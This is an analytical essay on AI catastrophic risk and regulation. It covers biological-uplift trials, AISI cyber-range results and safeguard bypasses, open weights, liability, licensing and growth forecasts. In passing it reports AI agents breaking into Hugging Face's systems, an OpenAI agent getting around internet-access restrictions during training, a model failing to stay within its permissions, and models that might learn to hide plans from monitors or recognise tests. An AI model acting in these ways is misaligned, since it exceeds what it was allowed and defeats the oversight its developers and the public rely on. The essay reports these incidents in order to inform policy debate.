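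The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the British government claimed that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That may be true of single steps, but Hong and colleagues' results provide little evidence that it is true of a whole sequence of steps.

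### What Anthropic concluded about weapons

Anthropic's own judgements sound more alarming. In May 2025 it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes one of the company's tests, in which participants planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial.

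A year later, Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The trial and these judgements can both be right. The trial tested beginners with models from mid-2025, whereas the 2026 judgement is about well-resourced groups using a model a year newer. Expertise matters because an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the correct answer by hand. The trial also tested for a visible effect, whereas Anthropic acted in 2025 as a precaution because it could not rule one out. A small trial with no significant result does not rule one out either. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as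 an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

The risk depends heavily on who gets the help. States that want such weapons already employ experts, and other states can deter them by threatening retaliation. A violent group with money and a few trained members is harder to deter, and AI might supply the expertise it lacks. Anthropic's finding is most worrying in the case of groups like this, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because publishing the full tests could help an attacker.

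### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking is easier to test, because a simulated network lets researchers run a whole attack without harming anyone. AISI builds such simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had doubled that success rate and solved a second range, Cooling Tower.

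AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) followed on 1 December. Zero Energy is a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
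| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The models received only a goal, and they devised experiments and built their own tools to reach it. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Henry de Zoete of AISI said the institute had expected the network to remain a challenge for much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026).

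The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. But Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

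Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of its own model. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves that level for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results fit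 the second description fairly well, although they came only from simulations. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers the full capabilities.

None of these results amounts to a catastrophe. The goal in Zero Energy was to take over one part of one company's network, whereas a catastrophic attack would have to disable vital systems widely and keep them disabled. The best argument that AI makes such an attack more feasible is that someone with enough computing power could run many copies of a capable model at once, while a skilled team can attack only a few targets at a time.

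### The attack on Britain's work and pensions department

On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion. It took many online services down as a precaution and confirmed two days later that the cause was a deliberate attack, as Pylas reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued. On 2 December, DWP said it was restoring services in stages and had no evidence of lost customer data, but was still investigating.

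The government made inconsistent statements about AI's role in the attack. On 30 November, Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature pointed to the use of AI, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled it, as Martin reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). That day, the Prime Minister's Office wrote in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI involvement.

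Martin notes that the government named no suspect and didn't say which agency had made the assessment. Burnham didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Officials inferred that AI was involved from the speed of the attack. They may well be right, but hackers have used fast automated tools for decades, so speed alone is weak evidence, and the investigators haven't yet published their findings.

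The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which had shut down services or compromised systems. But the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. AI has so far mostly given these attackers extra labour, whereas the first premise is about expertise. The evidence that AI gives hackers expertise comes mainly from the simulations.

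IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that Burnham also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but gave no breakdown. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for AI after so many warnings. The NCSC also forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such attacks can be severe without being catastrophic. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover disrupted the wider economy for a long time, but the country kept functioning.

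### Safeguards and open weights

Developers add filters, suspend accounts that look suspicious, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards are improving. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation. The added difficulty stops casual attackers, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems.

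Safeguards are much weaker for an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't see what people do with it or take it back, and users can train it further to stop it refusing requests. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins in October 2026 and found it effective, but "not necessarily durable" when someone trained the model further.

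Open models are not far behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with the same delay, open models would reach similar abilities between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because the gap could widen again and Astra may have been an unusually large advance. Fakti.bg reported that AISI thinks open models with comparable abilities may appear in 2027.

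Attackers already get around developers' controls in both ways. The NCSC found them combining hacking software with cheap open models or with model access bought from illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

The case for open weights is still considerable. Independent researchers can study the models, and small firms and poorer countries can use them without depending on a few American companies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They found too little research to judge the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Hong and colleagues made this kind of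 comparison for novices in mid-2025, and the added risk appeared small. But a developer who underestimates the marginal risk cannot undo the release.

### Materials and hands-on skill

Besides instructions, an attacker needs materials, equipment, practice and a way to deliver the weapon, and AI helps less with these than with information. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks failed. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 did kill more than a dozen people.

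Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. They did not test whether people could set up a laboratory, acquire supplies or combine the separate steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention, so the trial left out some of the hardest obstacles. These obstacles are a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot can enable an amateur to kill many people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can help a group that already has a laboratory. They matter little in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs no rare materials and software can carry out most of an attack.

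### Whether defenders can keep up

AI that helps attackers can also help defenders. In September 2026, Clément Delangue told the Security Council how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, as The Indian Express reported. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

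Restricting models to prevent misuse can also hinder defenders. A security team investigating an attack asks many of the same questions as the attacker, so a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. Developers can give verified defenders fuller access, as OpenAI plans to do, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. However, attackers can use less restricted models too. The example also comes from a company whose business is sharing models, and the company contained the break-in but had failed to prevent it.

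Defenders have some advantages over attackers, because they know their own systems and can search them for flaws first. A British government project that uses frontier AI to check government code found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A few months' lead over open models is valuable if defenders use it to fix such flaws.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC called it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker doesn't care if a tool breaks the target's systems, but a hospital or a bank has to be sure an automated fix won't shut down something it needs. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Yet in January 2026 the British government admitted it could not meet its target of securing all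 its own organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030, as Martin notes. Well-run organisations may come out ahead while many others fall behind, and the NCSC warns this gap is widening.

Biological defence is slower still. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution take time. Stopping an attacker from getting the materials may be easier than responding to an attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. These checks work even if the customer has expert help from AI, but not every company does them.

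## The case for government safety oversight

The usual case for government oversight of AI begins with the fact that an AI company decides how careful to be, but other people bear most of the harm if it isn't careful enough. Similarly, a company that sells synthetic DNA saves money by not checking its orders, but other people suffer if a customer makes a weapon.

### Why a real risk is not enough

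A government could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still have no good reason to step in. States leave many risks alone because the people who create them also suffer from them. A chemical firm, for example, doesn't need a law to make it protect its own factory from fire. Government action can also fail, or do more damage than it prevents. The economist Harold Demsetz, in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), criticised the "nirvana approach" of comparing a flawed market with an ideal government. A fair comparison uses the officials, budgets and laws a country actually has.

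Supporters of oversight therefore have to explain why AI companies would take too little care if left alone. They give four reasons:

1. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
2. Competition penalises a company for being cautious.
3. Outsiders can't see what developers know about their models.
4. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, works only after the damage and is limited by what the company can pay.

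Even if all four are true, oversight is justified only if a government can improve on what the companies would do on their own, and many critics doubt that it can.

### Harm to outsiders and the limits of liability

Suppose that delaying a new model by six weeks would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. On average, the delay is worth $1 billion to society. If it costs the company $500 million and nobody else anything, society should want the delay. But if the company can lose at most $1 trillion, the delay is worth only $100 million to its owners, so they do better by releasing the model on time. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the possible damage is much larger than what the company can lose.

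Liability is meant to correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that it falls short when someone can't pay in full, because they ignore the harm they couldn't pay for. AI companies could pay for most ordinary accidents. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But a company can't pay victims with its market value, which would collapse after a catastrophe anyway. Compulsory insurance, which Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Security Council, would at least make insurers price the risk beforehand. Insurers also have limited funds, though, and they have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

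Developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a stake in avoiding it. This weakens the first premise less than it seems to, because a developer who believes a rival will build the same system anyway gains little safety by stopping and still loses the business.

Few people in the debate want to abolish liability, but participants disagree about what to add to it. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, would keep general law in force for AI, including judge-made liability rules, and add transparency duties for frontier developers. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to identify the industry's best safety practices. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for the category of risk they address. This would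 give developers a strong reason to adopt the practices. But if the practices missed a danger within that category, victims would lose their state-law claim, and developers would have little reason to look for dangers that CAISI hadn't listed.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants both regulation and liability, and doesn't want compliance with the rules to protect a company from being sued (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Making lawsuits easier would give developers a stronger incentive to be careful, but would not increase the amount a company is able to pay.

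### What only the developer knows

Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer properly isolates test agents or how the company's strongest unreleased model behaves. Even OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking METR's estimate of the company's research pace.

This lack of information also affects competition. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always took more interest in the practice after a few candidates had done so. This mechanism is plausible and needs no government, but it only works for practices that job candidates can see,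 so a company can neglect the rest without losing candidates.

### Whether competition penalises caution

Events in 2026 are a good test of the second premise. Anthropic, a company known for its caution, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

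Yet companies did pause later that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

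These pauses show that companies can act cautiously despite competition. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, when continuing would have brought bad publicity and political pressure. Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

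HotAir quotes sceptics who think Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as a sacrifice. They offer no evidence, but outsiders can do little to refute the claim. This difficulty is another example of the third premise.

A cautious company's rivals don't necessarily wait for it. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Christiano thinks fixing security might take a year, and a company that stopped for that long could lose its entire lead. The evidence supports a moderate version of the premise: companies can pause for weeks, but longer pauses put their competitive position at risk.

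OpenAI made a related complaint in a November 2026 statement. It said it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". If each company would wait as long as it knew the others were waiting, shared standards and reliable information might be enough. But if each would still prefer to go ahead, because it could then take the others' customers, only an enforceable rule will work. OpenAI's statement fits the first case, but a company in the second would have good reason to say the same thing. Amodei seems more worried about the second case, since, according to InfoCom, he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

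The companies can't easily solve either problem by themselves, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised companies on this legal risk soon after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei conceded in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested limited exemptions from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. So even a largely voluntary arrangement needs the state to permit it.

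### Licences, speed limits and thresholds

Bengio's licensing scheme, with one check before training and another before deployment, is the strictest of the three main proposals, but how strict it is depends on what counts as safe. If a licence required a method that fully ensures a model acts as intended, nobody could get one yet, and licensing would amount to a ban. If it required only that the developer had followed current best practice, every careful company would get one, even for a model with dangers nobody yet understood. AI regulators would have to set a standard between these extremes with far less evidence than aviation regulators, who have studied a century of crashes.

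Until June 2026, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency rules. Amodei then argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had shown that these rules were inadequate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published alongside the essay. Outside experts would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

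His November essay has five principles, which InfoCom and HotAir summarise:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
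- A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI works. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year. Either wait would prevent the most extreme forms of recursive self-improvement but hardly slow today's pace, especially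 as researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significant".

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, raised a similar objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports him saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is probably right about the waiting period, but less clearly right about the fifth principle, since an agency could set its thresholds low enough to slow everyone down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

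OpenAI's November statement is shorter and vaguer. In it, the company calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This resembles a series of licences, but OpenAI does not say who would issue them or what would happen to a company that went ahead without one. Reuters had reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that the company wanted binding national regulation.

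OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by measuring capability, mainly with perplexity but also with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of roughly 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Measuring perplexity takes few resources and produces a single number. But two companies can only compare their scores if they use the same text and divide it into words or word fragments in the same way. A developer can also train a model to be much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss dangerous abilities.

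For the first threshold, OpenAI would require models to be monitorable, meaning that people can tell what the models are doing. This addresses a real weakness, but training a model to pass a monitoring test might teach it to hide its plans, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

Companies' statements are weaker evidence than the laws they support. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the draft also required the harm to be imminent and would have overridden certain state laws. He called Amodei's November essay "very good", but said the draft was the only federal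 bill Anthropic had supported and did none of what the essay recommends, Common Dreams reports. As a fair test, Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

### What the law already requires

Several legislatures have already acted. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a chapter on general-purpose models. In the United States, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

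| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for "systemic risk" models (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
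| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

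Anthropic also supported SB 315, a transparency measure in Illinois, according to The Decoder. In 2026, the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the duties in the table were already in force.

The EU's law is much stronger than the two American ones. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, while the American acts rely on disclosure. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine under the EU law would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine under the American acts would be 0.002% of revenue. A fine that small won't change a developer's decision to release a model, although the publicity might.

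One clever feature of SB 53 is that it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. But a developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from weakening a pledge as it did in February 2026. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy, so a promise in one document may not appear in the other.

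Congress may still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor wrote in an explanation published in November that more protective state laws would survive. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let a strong federal law override state laws on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but would leave the states' powers intact until Congress passes one.

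A strong federal law is not close to passing. In September 2026, the White House chose a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but President Trump can veto whatever they pass. His administration has opposed Republican bills too. Broadband Breakfast reports that a Utah bill with duties similar to California's passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

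### Whether governments have the expertise

Governments need to understand AI models to check them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute also warned about definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

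This is as much an argument for hiring people as against regulation. AISI shows that a government can build a team capable of testing the best models, although the models' recent progress in hacking surprised AISI too. A government can also license private evaluators, as Amodei proposes. HotAir objects that Anthropic's investors, friends and relatives fund or run most of the organisations that could do this work. The article relies heavily on insinuation and doesn't show that these ties changed any evaluator's findings. But the worry about independence is reasonable, and it applies to any small field where most people know each other.

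*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, provides good evidence on how to make auditors more independent. It reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. A government could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way. Unlike with chimney emissions, though, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control, so the repeat measurements would be harder to copy.

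### Whether audits give false assurance

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this last problem means case-by-case approval cannot work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Models that recognise when they are being tested make this more likely. thezvi, who supports audits, fears that a company could meet the requirements for risk reports while defeating their purpose. He also says that the evaluators now working inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

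The industries that Amodei takes as models have had such failures. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Federal Reserve supervisors found many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough, as the Fed's own review acknowledged.

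False assurance does the most harm when people relax other precautions because a model has passed a safety test. If passing protected a company from lawsuits, as Liccardo suggests, a bad test could leave the public worse off than no test. The damage would be smaller if the company remained liable and had to keep monitoring the model. An audit can also be useful without proving that a model is safe. For example, if an evaluator finds that a company's agents can reach the internet, that is worth fixing even if the model's goals remain uncertain.

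### State power over AI

Some critics worry that the state will be too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, a French technology entrepreneur, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government that can shut down a model for safety reasons can also shut one down because it dislikes its output or its owner. The institute says the White House has already used its discretion over model evaluations unfairly. It wants a clear definition of catastrophic risk and a requirement that the government defend any shutdown before a judge.

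The institute praises the threshold in Anthropic's October draft for being clear. California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which risks a company must assess and report, but the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. For that purpose the threshold is less clear than it looks, because officials would have to predict that a model would kill more than 50 people. If a judge demanded strong proof, the government could rarely act before the harm occurred. If weak proof were enough, officials would have much of the discretion that the Cato Institute fears.

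Capability thresholds could partly solve this. A court can check whether a model broke into a specified test network more easily than it can check a forecast of deaths. The legislature would decide in advance which abilities require which safeguards, so officials would have less room to single out a company. They would still have some, because someone has to choose and update the tests.

Judicial review also takes time, but a law could let an agency impose a short block immediately and require it to justify a longer one in court. A wrongful two-week block would cost a developer money, whereas a wrongful release of an open-weight model can be impossible to reverse. Anthropic already waits two weeks before letting new models help with research.

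## The case that warnings and rules hold back growth

When a regulator blocks a model for two weeks, the developer loses money. Critics of oversight say this is the smallest part of the cost. Patients, workers and other firms also get the model's benefits two weeks later, and if a rule keeps a company from starting up at all, they never get them. The critics' case has five premises:

1. AI will add greatly to economic growth.
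2. Safety rules raise developers' costs and delay their products.
3. Fixed costs favour large incumbents over newcomers.
4. Many differing laws multiply the burden.
5. Alarm itself deters investment and adoption, even where no rule applies.

The case depends most on the first premise, because if AI adds little to growth, slowing AI down would do little harm to it. The other four premises describe separate ways of losing growth, and the losses add up, so refuting one of them only weakens the case.

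People who accept the argument usually favour permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defends that principle at length, arguing that people learn what a technology is good for, and where it is dangerous, mainly by trying it out. An official who must approve products in advance will block some whose value nobody foresaw, and the public never finds out what it missed. His main example is the commercial internet, where American companies could launch a website without asking anyone. Thierer makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, so he and the supporters of oversight disagree partly about what counts as compelling.

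### How much growth is at stake

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, is near the bottom of that range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

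He gets roughly this figure by multiplying four numbers. AI can affect about 19.9% of tasks, and within ten years using it will be worth the expense for about 23% of those. It saves about 27% of the labour cost of such a task, and labour makes up about 57% of the task's total cost. The product is about 0.7%.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years of widespread adoption. That compounds to about 16%, more than 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

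*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's own formula to reach an even higher figure, 20% over a decade. It replaces his 27% with a productivity gain of 175%, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. But the calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth automating and treats the productivity gain as a saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive needs about 36% of the time for the same work, a saving of 64%. Correcting both errors gives about 1.7%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also started from Acemoglu's framework, assumed that AI affects a wider range of jobs, and estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

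In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put the competing assumptions into one model. They work for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI developer, but they assign no probabilities to their three scenarios.

| Assumptions and result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
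| How often people use AI when doing those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Each assumption is at most about 3.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the gain in GDP is 20 times as large. Economists who disagree moderately about each assumption can therefore reach very different estimates of the gain.

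Much of that disagreement is about artificial general intelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers tend to expect it and most economists do not. Acemoglu thinks AI will do well at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing a recording, and badly at tasks like teaching a class or diagnosing a cough. Korinek thinks tasks get harder gradually and AI will keep progressing to harder ones. Another question is whether AI can automate research and so permanently speed up growth. Even in their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical work still slows research down. They regard this as a probable lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

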